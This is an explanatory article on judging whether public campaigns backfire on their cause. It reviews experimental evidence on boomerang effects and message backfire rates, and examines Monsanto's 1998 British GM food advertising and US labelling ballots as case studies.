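# How to tell in advance whether a public campaign will harm its own cause

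## What does it mean for a campaign to harm its own cause?

A public campaign is an organised effort to advance a stated cause, whether by advertising, protest, lobbying, public information or a push for a law. Its sponsor is whoever runs or pays for it. Health ministries campaign for vaccination, industries campaign for their technologies, and activists campaign against both. A campaign backfires when it leaves its cause worse off than if nobody had campaigned. The usual worry is that a campaign will change nothing, but researchers in political science, psychology and health communication have also studied campaigns that backfire.

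A campaign harms its cause when it leaves the cause worse off than it would have been without the campaign. Commentators often say a campaign has backfired when they mean that people dislike it or that it achieved nothing. An unpopular campaign may still do its cause some good. Only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, a climate group that disrupted traffic and sporting events between 2022 and 2025, but Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, concluded that the group had not turned the public or policymakers against climate policy. An advertisement can also be popular and still leave fewer people doing what it recommends.

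### The missing comparison

Suppose a campaign has run. Y₁ is the state of its cause at some later date, and Y₀ is the state the cause would have been in on that date had the campaign never run. The campaign's effect is Y₁ − Y₀, and the campaign backfires when that difference is negative. Polls can estimate Y₁, but nobody can observe Y₀ because it is a counterfactual.

Polls taken before and after a campaign measure the change in support over time, not how much of it the campaign caused. Support may also shift because prices rise, governments fall or opponents run their own campaigns. If support drops four points during a campaign but would have dropped seven without it, the campaign helped. If support rises two points but would have risen five, the campaign backfired, though its sponsor will probably consider it a success. Berglund and colleagues point out that public concern can also make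 a movement grow, so a movement and its popularity may rise together without the movement having caused the rise in popularity.

To judge whether a campaign harmed its cause, researchers compare people who were exposed to it with a similar group who were not. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) defines harm at the level of the individual. Each person has three possible attitudes: the ones they would express after reading favourable information, unfavourable information, or none. A person moves the wrong way if favourable information leaves them less favourable than no information would have, or if unfavourable information leaves them more favourable. Since nobody can both read a message and not read it, researchers compare group averages instead. If a group's average moves the wrong way, at least some of its members must have done so, but some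 members may also have moved the wrong way when the average moves the right way.

Poor measurement can also make a campaign appear to backfire when it hasn't. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a repeat of an earlier experiment, psychologists questioned people before and after a correction and included a group who saw no correction. They used several questions for each attitude because single questions are often unreliable and earlier work had linked them to findings of backfire. Another replication study, *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, raises the possibility that participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly.

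### Boomerang, backlash, backfire

A boomerang effect occurs when people exposed to a message move in the direction opposite to the one intended. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet noticed "several boomerangs" of this kind in 1944, among people who resented what they had read or heard. Guess and Coppock call the same thing backlash. Many writers also treat backfire as a synonym, but it refers to harm to the cause as a whole. A campaign can therefore boomerang on some of its audience and still help its cause overall, or persuade most of its audience and still backfire. Campaigns can also go wrong in other ways. The reference entry *Health Campaigns* describes a typology by the communication scholars Cho and Salmon with at least eleven kinds of unintended effect, including obfuscation, which leaves people confused about a risk.

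A backlash is a strong negative reaction to a campaign or policy, whether or not the cause suffers on balance. Scholars disagree about how much the word should cover. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a large, negative and enduring shift of opinion in response to an event such as a court ruling. *Backlash to Climate Policy* (Patterson, 2023) defines it as an abrupt and forceful reaction by many actors who want to reverse a policy, often by extraordinary means. *Climate policy backlash* (Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026), a review of the climate literature, found the term used in fragmented and inconsistent ways and concluded that backlash can have positive as well as negative effects on climate policy. That is a good reason to distinguish backlash from backfire, because an angry reaction is easy to see but does not show whether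 the cause was harmed.

### Harm to what?

A campaign can help one part of its cause while damaging another. Berglund and colleagues classify the possible damage by whether it affects public opinion or public policy, and by whether it affects the campaign's demand or the social movement behind it.

| | The demand | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Has the campaign turned the public against what it asks for? | Has it turned the public against the wider movement? |
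| Public policy | Has it made policy on the demand worse? | Has it increased repression? |

To use the grid, a critic has to specify the harm. Someone who calls a road blockade counterproductive may mean that drivers now oppose the demand, that they now despise environmentalists, or that parliament will pass harsher protest laws, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The top right square is the hardest to fill in, because a movement contains many groups. A radical group that makes itself hated may make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or it may cost them support too. Sociologists call the resulting change in support for the moderates, up or down, the radical flank effect.

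Berglund and colleagues hesitate over the bottom right square. They grant that a government cited Just Stop Oil to justify its anti-protest laws, but they think it unfair to blame the repression on the people who suffer it. (Two of the three have belonged to other civil-disobedience climate groups.) That is a reasonable judgement of responsibility, but whether the campaign did harm depends on whether the laws would have been milder had the group never existed. If so, that counts as harm, whoever deserves the blame.

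The grid fits protest better than it fits some other campaigns. The success of a vaccination drive depends on how many people get vaccinated, and the success of an anti-drug campaign depends on how many take drugs, so for these campaigns the top left square has to include behaviour as well as opinion.

In a fifth outcome, which falls outside the grid, a campaign wins its demand but damages the deeper aim that the demand was meant to serve. For example, campaigners might secure a carbon tax that gives its opponents a grievance to organise around. The opponents could then win office, repeal the tax and leave every party afraid to propose another. All four squares might have looked healthy on the day the tax became law. Utrecht University's *From pushback to progress* cites the rollback of carbon pricing in Australia after a long and acrimonious political debate. The repeal alone doesn't show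 whether that case belongs here, because that depends on what climate policy Australia would have had if nobody had won the carbon price.

### Routes to harm

Reactance is the resistance people feel when they think somebody is taking away their freedom to choose. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) describes how a message threatens a freedom and the threat produces anger and counter-arguments, which reduce persuasion. People may then recover the freedom directly, by doing the forbidden thing, or indirectly, by belittling whoever sent the message. In two experiments with Swiss advertisements against car travel, an angry face, a camera looking up at the speaker, and a good choice shown beside a bad one were each associated with a stronger sense of threat and less persuasion. The experiments compared one picture with another, so they show that some advertisements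 persuade less than others. They don't show a boomerang, in which a message moves people away from its position.

A message can also make the unwanted behaviour look common. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing fossil wood and the park's own signs had emphasized the 14 tons lost each year. The researchers placed marked pieces of wood along paths with different signs. Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces (19 of 240) when the sign said many past visitors had taken wood, and 1.67% (5 of 300) when it asked people not to remove the wood. The study did not include a path without a sign, so it leaves open whether the sign about past visitors led to more theft than no sign would have.

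People may also resist a campaign because they distrust its sponsor. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats concern about deception as a motive for resistance separate from threatened freedom. A listener may have no objection to the advice but still wonder why a company or ministry is so keen to give it. If the reason looks like self-interest, the campaign itself can make the listener doubt the cause.

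A position on an issue can become a sign of party loyalty. Guess and Coppock summarise the legal scholar Dan Kahan's argument that people may find it "expressively rational" to reject a scientific consensus, because doing so confirms their membership of a group. A campaign can speed this up by recruiting most of its visible supporters from one side. An opponent can also link the campaign to a party, as when a Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. After that, the other side sees even a good argument as coming from an opponent.

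Counter-mobilisation means that opponents organise, spend, vote or legislate in response to a campaign. It can happen without any change in public opinion, so a sponsor who watches only the polls would miss it. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin and colleagues argue that resistance to advances in gay rights comes from elites who mobilise against them, which would explain why the press reports a strong backlash while researchers find no matching shift among the public.

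Spillover is a campaign's effect on people it did not reach directly or on matters it did not address. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari) found that attack advertising in an Italian mayoral race helped a third candidate, neither the attacker nor the target. *Political Information and Network Effects* (Egorov, Guriev and colleagues, 2025) found in an Argentine election experiment that leaflets against Javier Milei cost him votes among recipients but won him more among other voters in the same precincts.

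### An invented example

Such a loss can escape notice. In an invented example, a campaign reaches 30% of a country's ten million adults. Among those three million, support for the cause rises 2 points above what it would have been without the campaign, a gain of 60,000 supporters. The other seven million only hear about the campaign from irritated friends and hostile newspapers, and their support falls by 1 point, a loss of 70,000. Overall, the campaign lowers support by 0.1 points (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1), or 10,000 supporters.

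A sponsor who surveys the people reached will find the 2-point gain and report a success. A more careful sponsor, who uses the unreached as a control group, will find an even larger gain of 2 − (−1) = 3 points, because the campaign lowered support in the control group. Only a comparison with similar places where nobody campaigned would show the overall loss. Even then, two polls would need nearly two million respondents each to distinguish a 0.1-point loss from ordinary sampling error.

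The result also depends on reach. If the two reactions had been the same but the campaign had reached more than a third of the country, it would have produced a net gain. In general, a campaign that reaches a share r of the public and moves them d points in its favor backfires if the rest of the public moves against it by more than rd/(1 − r) points, which is about 0.86 in this example.

### Which evidence can show harm

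A randomised trial is the best evidence for a claim of harm. Because the campaign is assigned at random, the people or places left out give a fair estimate of Y₀. As the invented example shows, if the campaign can spread from one person to the next, researchers have to randomise whole towns or precincts. However, trials tend to be short and local. Researchers can't assign a campaign to half a parliament, so trials provide little evidence about counter-mobilisation by legislators, and claims about policy usually rest on weaker evidence than claims about opinion.

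The natural experiment comes next. In it, an accident, a border or an administrative rule gives a campaign to some people and withholds it from others. It can cover a whole country over several years. Its strength depends on the argument that the accident, border or rule was otherwise unrelated to the outcome, which critics could not dispute in the same way if a coin toss had decided who got the campaign.

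In a panel survey, interviewers return to the same people, so they can see whether those who noticed a campaign changed more than those who did not. But people choose what they notice, and someone already turning against a cause may pay more attention to advertisements for it, which will then seem to have caused the change. Repeated polls, which use a fresh sample each time, are weaker evidence still, because they show how far the public moved but not which people moved or why. Polls are more useful when they run for a long time before and after the campaign and when a similar country or region without the campaign supplies a comparison.

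A sponsor's admission comes last because it is weak evidence of harm without other support. The sponsor can't observe Y₀ any better than anyone else can, and new managers sometimes have reasons to call their predecessors' work a disaster. But an admission in internal memos or minutes can be excellent evidence of what the sponsor knew and when, which no trial or poll can recover afterwards.

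## How often do campaigns backfire?

Before looking at any particular campaign, a forecaster would want to know the base rate, which is the share of all comparable campaigns that backfire. Calculating it would require a complete list of campaigns, including the unremarkable ones, and an estimate of what would have happened without each of them. Nobody has compiled such a list, but researchers have run many experiments on single messages. For some years, many scholars took these experiments to show that attempts at persuasion often make matters worse.

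### Corrections that strengthen false beliefs

Much of that reputation goes back to two rounds of experiments on students. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story about President Bush defending the Iraq war. A randomly chosen group got a version that also reported the official Duelfer Report's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons before the invasion. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before the troops arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who didn't see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64% of those who did. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed after seeing it.

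Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect", but strictly it is a boomerang, because it concerns the readers of one message and doesn't show whether any cause was harmed. They tried again in 2006 with 197 students and simpler wording, and the correction worked on conservatives. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue boomeranged, and agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67% among 60 conservatives. A correction aimed at liberals, about stem cell research, did not change their views. A footnote reports that another test, on a claim from the film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, found nothing of importance. Two of the five tests produced boomerangs, both in groups of a few dozen people, and the increase in the first was about five students.

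*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. It tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any issue. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant response on 83% of the issues among conservatives, 85% among liberals and 96% among moderates. At an earlier stage, with 36 issues, Wood and Porter had found one backfire, again on Iraqi weapons, but they told the journalism institute Poynter (2016) that it disappeared when they simplified the question. If the 52 issues were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a true backfire rate of up to about 6%.

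Psychologists had also proposed that a correction can backfire by repeating a myth and so making it familiar. Ecker et al. (2020) found substantial evidence against this. People who first saw a false claim in its correction ended up with no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, traced much of the apparent effect to the survey questions. People who answer a vague question twice often give two different answers, and some of those changes go the wrong way by chance. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, wrote that researchers and journalists had exaggerated his own finding, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

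Some studies still report backfires. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* lists several on climate and energy: among Republicans who read about the health impacts of climate change, conservatives who learned how others use energy, and strong believers in free markets who learned of the scientific consensus on warming. In *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, left-wing participants' intentions to act weakened somewhat. These backfires all occurred in subgroups, and the subgroups differ from study to study. A researcher who checks 20 independent subgroups for a message that has no effect has about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant backfire in at least one. The backfire from one vaccine correction is harder to dismiss as chance, because the correction lowered wary people's intention to vaccinate in two studies.

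### Arguments and advertisements

Most campaigns argue for something rather than correct a factual claim. Guess and Coppock tested arguments in three experiments, on issues chosen to cover a range of possible triggers of a backfire. They asked people's opinions in one survey and showed them the material in a second, so they could look separately at people whose opinions it contradicted.

The first experiment, run in June 2016 about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some participants saw graphs from an invented academic article showing that gun control reduced deaths and assaults, others saw graphs showing that it increased them, and the rest saw no graphs. Neither version changed views on specific policies much. Among people who had favoured stricter laws, the evidence against gun control lowered their support by 7 or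 8 points, whereas a boomerang effect would have raised it.

In the second, 1,170 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched two videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of a higher wage who saw two videos in favour raised their preferred minimum by about 60 cents, though that estimate is imprecise, and supporters who saw two videos against lowered theirs by $1.70. In the third, 683 people with firm views on the death penalty read pairs of research reports on whether it deters crime. Reading two reports with evidence for deterrence, rather than two with evidence against it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

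Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates across the three experiments, and 23 were in the expected direction. The exception was tiny and well within sampling error. In follow-up surveys at least ten days later, the effects in the second and third experiments were weaker but still present.

Those researchers chose their own messages, which real sponsors might never have used. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) instead analyzes every qualifying test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on the platform Swayable in the 2018 and 2020 American elections. These 146 experiments tested 617 video advertisements from 51 campaigns on about half a million respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign's advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving, and then said how likely they were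 to vote for the candidate. Campaigns could not withhold embarrassing results, so there is no publication bias.

Hewitt and colleagues estimate the advertisements' average true effect and how widely the true effects vary after removing sampling error. If the true effects follow a bell curve, those two numbers give the share of advertisements that did harm. They do not count the harmful advertisements, and counting negative test results would be misleading, because a test on a few hundred people can easily come out negative by chance.

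| Races | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) | Implied share of harmful advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.27 | 1.42 | 5.5% |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.6% |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.6% |

That is about ten of the 617, or under 2%. The spread is uncertain, and using the top of its 95% interval in each row raises the overall share to about 7%.

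Hewitt and colleagues also had assistants code the advertisements for tone, messenger, emotion and other traits. The traits linked to success in one election usually weren't linked to it in the next. Pushiness was the only trait with a consistent, significant link in every set of races where they measured it. Viewers warmed more to the candidate after pushier advertisements, although the theory of reactance would suggest the opposite. However, the coders agreed poorly on which advertisements were pushy, and the link did not hold for vote choice.

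The archive is a limited guide to public campaigns because it covers only advertisements for or against candidates, not those about issues. Professionals made the advertisements and thought them worth testing, so amateur efforts may do worse. Hewitt and colleagues also cite a collection of 4,964 website experiments with an average effect of almost exactly zero, which suggests that about half of the changes did worse than the alternative. But those experiments don't measure backfire, because they compared one design with another, whereas the advertising tests compared a message with no message.

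### Public anger over gay rights

Even if single messages rarely backfire, a campaign's victory might still enrage the public. Before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, commentators on both sides warned it against going too fast. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of that warning. The researchers recruited 2,402 people through Mechanical Turk and randomly gave each an invented news story about a state court legalising gay marriage, a legislature doing so, a gay pride parade or, for the control group, gun control. *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage?* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) uses as its main measure a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings towards gays and lesbians from 0 (very cool) to 100 (very warm). The stories about gay rights did not lower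 the ratings, even among evangelical Christians.

An invented story about Oregon may be too weak to provoke people, so the researchers also used real events. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down most of the federal Defense of Marriage Act and cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California. The team repeated its survey over the next three days, according to the University of California, Irvine (UCI, 2015). Bishin and colleagues found no difference in support for gay marriage, in the intensity of people's feelings about it or in warmth towards gay people.

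Bishin and colleagues define backlash as an enduring shift in opinion, and three days is a short time in which to look for one. They also examined longer-running survey data, which they report rule out an earlier backlash that had already faded. The result is good evidence that there was no mass backlash over gay rights at a time when opinion was already moving towards them. The result might be different for an unpopular cause that was not already gaining support.

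### Why experiments may understate harm

Most of these experiments measured people minutes after a single exposure. A real campaign can run for months, and irritation may build up with repetition. The experiments also didn't include anyone arguing back. Guess and Coppock suggest that evidence might push people apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other, but they leave that for others to test.

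An opinion survey can miss the electoral losses that follow a campaign's victory. Iowa's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, and the next year voters removed three of its judges. Many people treat that vote as the textbook case of anti-gay backlash, but Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, attribute it to mobilisation by anti-gay elites. If they are right, the judges lost their seats without any general change in opinion. Same-sex couples in Iowa kept the right to marry, so the removals were a setback but do not by themselves show that the victory backfired.

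Tests like Swayable's also miss spillover, the effect on people who never received the message. The Argentine leaflets against Javier Milei would have counted as a success in such a test, because it would not have measured the votes the leaflets won him among recipients' neighbours.

A campaign can also cause harm that it wasn't designed to measure or prevent. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* describes a trial of short videos that teach viewers to recognise manipulative techniques before they encounter them. The videos had benefits, but the researchers also observed lower confidence in spotting manipulation, poorer judgement of harmless content and more willingness to share some manipulative posts. These effects were mostly small and varied with the context.

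### Why lists of famous failures overstate it

Collections of disastrous campaigns make backfiring look more common than it is, because their compilers choose campaigns that went wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 campaigns backfire, and writers retell half of those but only 1% of the rest. Readers will hear of ten failures and about ten other campaigns, and may conclude that half of all campaigns backfire when the true rate is 2%. Many of the listed failures also lack any comparison with what would have happened without the campaign, so some of these campaigns may have helped a cause that was losing anyway.

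Academic journals can produce a milder version of the same distortion. Guess and Coppock point out that researchers who find a clear boomerang effect can draw a firm conclusion, but those who find none can't be sure whether some people still moved the wrong way. The firm conclusion is likely to attract more attention.

### A rate for messages, none for campaigns

A reasonable estimate is that 1% to 7% of individual, professionally made messages do harm, judged by each message's average effect on the people who see it. The lower end comes from the advertising archive. The upper end allows for the archive's uncertainty and agrees with the highest rate that Wood and Porter's results on 52 issues leave possible. The estimate applies best to American audiences and to effects measured soon after exposure.

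Nobody has a defensible base rate for whole campaigns, because there is no full list of them and, for most, no estimate of how the cause would have fared without them. Nearly all the experiments do not measure counter-mobilisation and spillover, which could do most of the damage. The rate at which messages backfire is not even a strict minimum for campaigns, since a campaign whose advertisements put viewers off might still gain from an opponent's overreaction. A forecaster can start from a chance of a few percent that the message itself backfires, and would then have to justify any higher figure from the campaign's reach and the opponents it is likely to rouse.

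## What do the campaigns over GM food show?

Genetically modified (GM) food contains ingredients from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory. In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, an American company that had developed a soya bean that could survive the company's weedkiller, spent £1 million on advertisements to win the British over to GM food. Opposition in Britain rose while the advertisements ran. According to Democracy Now!'s *Monsanto's Seeds of Discord* (1999), the campaign had backfired by the following May and led many British retailers to bar GM products. Monsanto had no control group, but Greenpeace obtained the company's private polling, so outsiders can check this account against it.

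### The campaign and its opponents

Until 1996 Britons were mildly in favour of GM technology. *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office, recounts that two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste and shoppers received it fairly well. Then, in March 1996, a minister announced that people had probably caught a fatal new brain disease from beef infected with BSE, or "mad cow" disease. Many people stopped trusting official assurances about food. That autumn American soya began arriving in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Soya goes into about 60% of processed food, so most people would soon be eating unlabelled GM ingredients.

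Monsanto turned to the London advertising agency Bartle Bogle Hegarty in September 1997. Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* reported that the agency had four months to find out which messages appealed to people and whether advertising was suitable. The advertisements began on the first weekend of June 1998. They aimed to increase acceptance among the "upper socio-economic segment" of society, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. In *Selling a Revolution*, the anti-GM campaigner Holder (1999) described several full-page advertisements a week in newspapers whose readers might influence decision-makers.

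Monsanto's advertisements were mostly text. One began "Food biotechnology is a matter of opinions", invited readers to hear all of them and then gave its own, which Reuters Events summarises as healthier food, cheaper crops and less reliance on pesticides. Bruno (2022), in *Un caso di greenwashing ormai classico*, points out that the last line gave contact details for Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, two of the company's fiercest critics.

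On 8 June 1998 the *Daily Telegraph* published an attack on GM crops by the Prince of Wales, an organic farmer. By 26 June the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's watchdog, had received 12 complaints about GM advertisements. Farmers Weekly's *GMads complaints* (1998) lists the Green Party, the Soil Association and GeneWatch as the largest groups behind them. Monsanto also gave its opponents material to use against it. Marketing Week's *Monsanto warns of high prices for ‘natural’ foods* quoted an executive who expected GM-free food to become very expensive. Iceland, a frozen-food chain that had already given up GM ingredients in its own products, called this "frightening".

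The watchdog took more than a year to rule. In February 1999 the *Observer* obtained a draft ruling, which the newspaper said condemned the claims as "wrong, unproven, misleading and confusing" (article reproduced in GMWatch's *Monsanto's shameful record of false advertising*). The final ruling, in August, was narrower. According to Monsanto (1999), the authority received 14 complaints, upheld four and rejected nine. Two of the four concerned advertisements that seemed to imply that Britain had approved the company's GM potatoes and tomatoes. Monsanto had also claimed 20 years of safety testing but could document only 16, and it had quoted academics without making clear that experts disagreed. Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto ads make complaints top 10* (2000) gives the number of upheld complaints as 81, probably counting each person who wrote in.

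### Monsanto's polls

Stan Greenberg, an American pollster who had worked for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, tracked British opinion for Monsanto. His October 1998 memo reached Greenpeace, which gave it to the press in November. Greenberg wrote that support was collapsing and that the team kept thinking it had reached the low point. By September, 51% of the public found GM ingredients unacceptable and 25% found them acceptable, according to Farmers Weekly's *Document leak hits Monsanto* (1998).

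News reports disagree about the starting figure. The Independent's *Public rejects genetically modified food* quotes Greenberg as giving 35% for the previous year, 44% before the summer and 51% "now". *Farmers Weekly* also gives 35%. Only *BioWorld* reports 38%, for October 1997. The 35% figure is almost certainly right because it comes from a direct quotation, but *BioWorld* supplies the dates of the polls and a separate question on the term "genetic modification".

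| Question | October 1997 | May 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM ingredients unacceptable, per The Independent | 35% | 44% | 51% |
| GM ingredients unacceptable, per BioWorld | 38% | not given | 51% |
| Negative view of the term "genetic modification", per BioWorld | 36% | 44% | 50% |

Arthur (1998), in *It's hard to swallow*, used only the last two polls. He wrote that opposition to GM ingredients had risen from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it, and that Monsanto had drawn people's attention to the GM food already on their shelves.

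### What the company admitted

In March 1999 Monsanto's president, Hendrik Verfaillie, admitted that the company's European promotion had backfired, according to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999). He said that some consumer groups and environmental activists had outsmarted the company. In its August statement on the ruling, Monsanto conceded that it had perhaps not allowed enough for the differences between British and American culture. In October the chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference by video link: "We have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded." He also said that many people had seen the company's confidence as arrogance, according to Maclean's' *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (1999).

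These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem. "Backfired" is the magazine's paraphrase of Verfaillie, and Shapiro was talking about the company's conduct in general, which included selling unlabelled soya and developing seeds that would grow into sterile plants. He was also trying to make peace. Vidal (1999) reported that Monsanto's shares had fallen 35% in a year and that the company had just abandoned its research on sterile seeds.

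### Did the advertisements cause the fall in support?

More than half of the rise in opposition came before the first advertisement appeared. Between October 1997 and May 1998, the share calling GM ingredients unacceptable rose nine points, or about 1.3 points a month. At that pace it would have reached about 49% in September, and the actual figure was 51%. That leaves only about two points for the advertisements to explain. With *BioWorld*'s figure of 38% for October 1997, three to four points are left, and on the "genetic modification" question, one to two.

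Sampling error alone could produce the two-point gap. If Greenberg interviewed 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on that gap would be about six points either way. The polls are therefore compatible with the campaign having done some harm, had no effect or slightly slowed the fall.

Other events pushed opinion the same way that summer. In July English Nature, the government's wildlife agency, called for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting. In August the scientist Arpad Pusztai claimed on television that GM potatoes had damaged rats' immune systems, and the House of Commons banned GM food from its restaurants. New European labelling rules took effect in September. Durant and Lindsey list these events, along with the Prince's article and Iceland's decision, as the significant ones of 1998, but not the advertisements. The omission is only mild evidence that the advertisements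 mattered little, because their subject was the press coverage of 1999. However, they trace the change in opinion to BSE and the mixed soya.

The Pusztai affair became a national story in February 1999, when about 20 scientists supported him in a letter to the *Guardian*. GM food then led the news for eight to ten days. Greenberg had finished his polling months earlier, so the coverage could not have affected his 51%. The watchdog's criticism did not start the coverage, because the *Observer* published the draft ruling on 28 February, after the story had left the front pages.

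The advertisements could still have done harm by provoking the opposition. The evidence on this concerns the Prince of Wales, whose article appeared within about two days of the campaign's launch. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter-spun*, a *Guardian* column of 9 June, argued that the Prince had taken Monsanto's call for debate at face value. *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*, in *The Irish Times*, attributes the timing to luck. The Prince had little time to write a reply, though he may have known what was coming. Without the campaign, he would probably have published something similar that year.

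Democracy Now! linked the campaign to the retailers' bans, but that link is also doubtful. Iceland announced its decision in April, before the campaign launched. Greenberg's team interviewed executives at six other chains in late September, and the complaints quoted in the press were about the soya. One executive was angry that Monsanto had "foisted" it on the shops without preparing consumers. Greenberg concluded that the company had badly mismanaged the introduction of GM food and left retailers to win public acceptance.

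Greenberg did not blame the advertisements for the collapse, either. He wrote that it had "overwhelmed" them. He also found growing support among MPs, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite", and this elite was the audience Monsanto had paid to reach. This is evidence that the advertisements did not simply backfire among their readers, although lobbying may explain the support from MPs and civil servants. The campaign may still have lost support among everyone else, who heard about it from its critics. Greenberg could not test this by comparing towns that got the advertisements with towns that didn't, because Monsanto had placed them in national newspapers.

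Comparing countries does not help much. Monsanto also advertised in Germany, where a second leaked memo described a "maturing crisis". Holder contrasts Britain and Germany with the Netherlands, where the company's consultants worked more quietly, briefing journalists six months before the soya arrived so that the story would be stale by the time environmental groups took it up. The Dutch debate stayed muted. But Holder chose successes to illustrate a new industry strategy, and Britain was also at the centre of the BSE crisis.

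The advertisements failed to stop the fall in support, and they gave opponents a ruling to quote. Nobody has proved that they left GM food worse off than silence would have. If Monsanto seriously damaged its cause in Britain, the unlabelled soya is a much more likely reason than the advertisements, and that was a commercial decision rather than a campaign.

### What anyone could see beforehand

Several warnings were public before the launch. Greenpeace's *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say “No!” to Genetically Engineered Products* cites European surveys from 1991, 1993 and 1996 in which knowledge of the technology and scepticism about it rose together. That was a bad sign for an information campaign, though one need not have caused the other. In 1996, 74% of Europeans wanted labels on GM food and 53% thought the regulations inadequate. Retailers had complained since the first mixed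 shipments.

In 1997 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller also advised EuropaBio, the European biotechnology association, to stay off the "killing fields" of health and environmental risk, because companies lost their credibility when people saw a profit motive. Distrust of the sponsor is a warning sign in other cases too. Burson-Marsteller wanted regulators and politicians to defend the products instead. Yet Greenberg reported that in "earlier focus groups" support for a seed fell when people heard that British food safety agencies had approved it. The published extracts don't date those groups, but if Monsanto ran them before June 1998, it knew that its most obvious reassurance reduced support.

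*Marketing Week* came closest to predicting a backfire. Nine months before the launch, it warned that advertising might plant "fears that were never there in the first place". Monsanto knew of the danger, and an insider told the magazine that the company was "treading carefully". By May 1998 Monsanto had Greenberg's second poll, which showed a steep fall in support. According to *The Irish Times*, some people in the company knew that the advertisements would not turn opinion around, but that is not the same as predicting that they would do harm.

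Other informed people wrongly expected Monsanto's side to win. Monbiot recalled that, as the launch approached, campaigners feared the battle was "all over bar the shouting". On the launch weekend Swiss voters rejected a ban on genetic engineering by two to one, and the industry group EuropaBio expected the result to influence opinion across Europe, according to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto hits back at Prince’s attack on GMOs* (1998).

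The first weeks of the campaign gave little further evidence of its effect. Monbiot declared that the strategy had "spectacularly" misfired when the campaign was only a few days old, too early for anyone to have measured its effect. Twelve complaints in three weeks showed that organised opponents were paying attention, but Monsanto might have expected that, since it had printed their contact details. The September poll was the first solid evidence on opinion after the launch, and by then Monsanto had already spent the money.

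### The fight over labels in the United States

In 1997 an industry source told *Marketing Week* that Monsanto feared labels would alarm shoppers. The company fought compulsory labels in the United States for years, while campaigners tried to introduce them by popular vote. California's Proposition 37, in November 2012, would have required labels on many GM foods. Its opponents, whose largest donor was Monsanto, spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as its supporters. In a September poll for the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times*, 61% of voters favoured the measure. By late October only 44% did, and it lost with 48.6% of the vote. Washington State's voters narrowly rejected a similar measure a year later.

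These fights test the idea that publicity alone makes people afraid. After the two ballot campaigns and bills in at least 20 other states, Rutgers University's *Most Americans Pay Little Attention to Genetically Modified Foods, Survey Says* found that 53% of Americans knew very little or nothing about GM food, and 25% had never heard of it. The publicity clearly had not made the country preoccupied with GM food. However, the opponents' advertisements were mostly about grocery bills and badly drafted rules, which gave viewers less reason to think about what was in their food.

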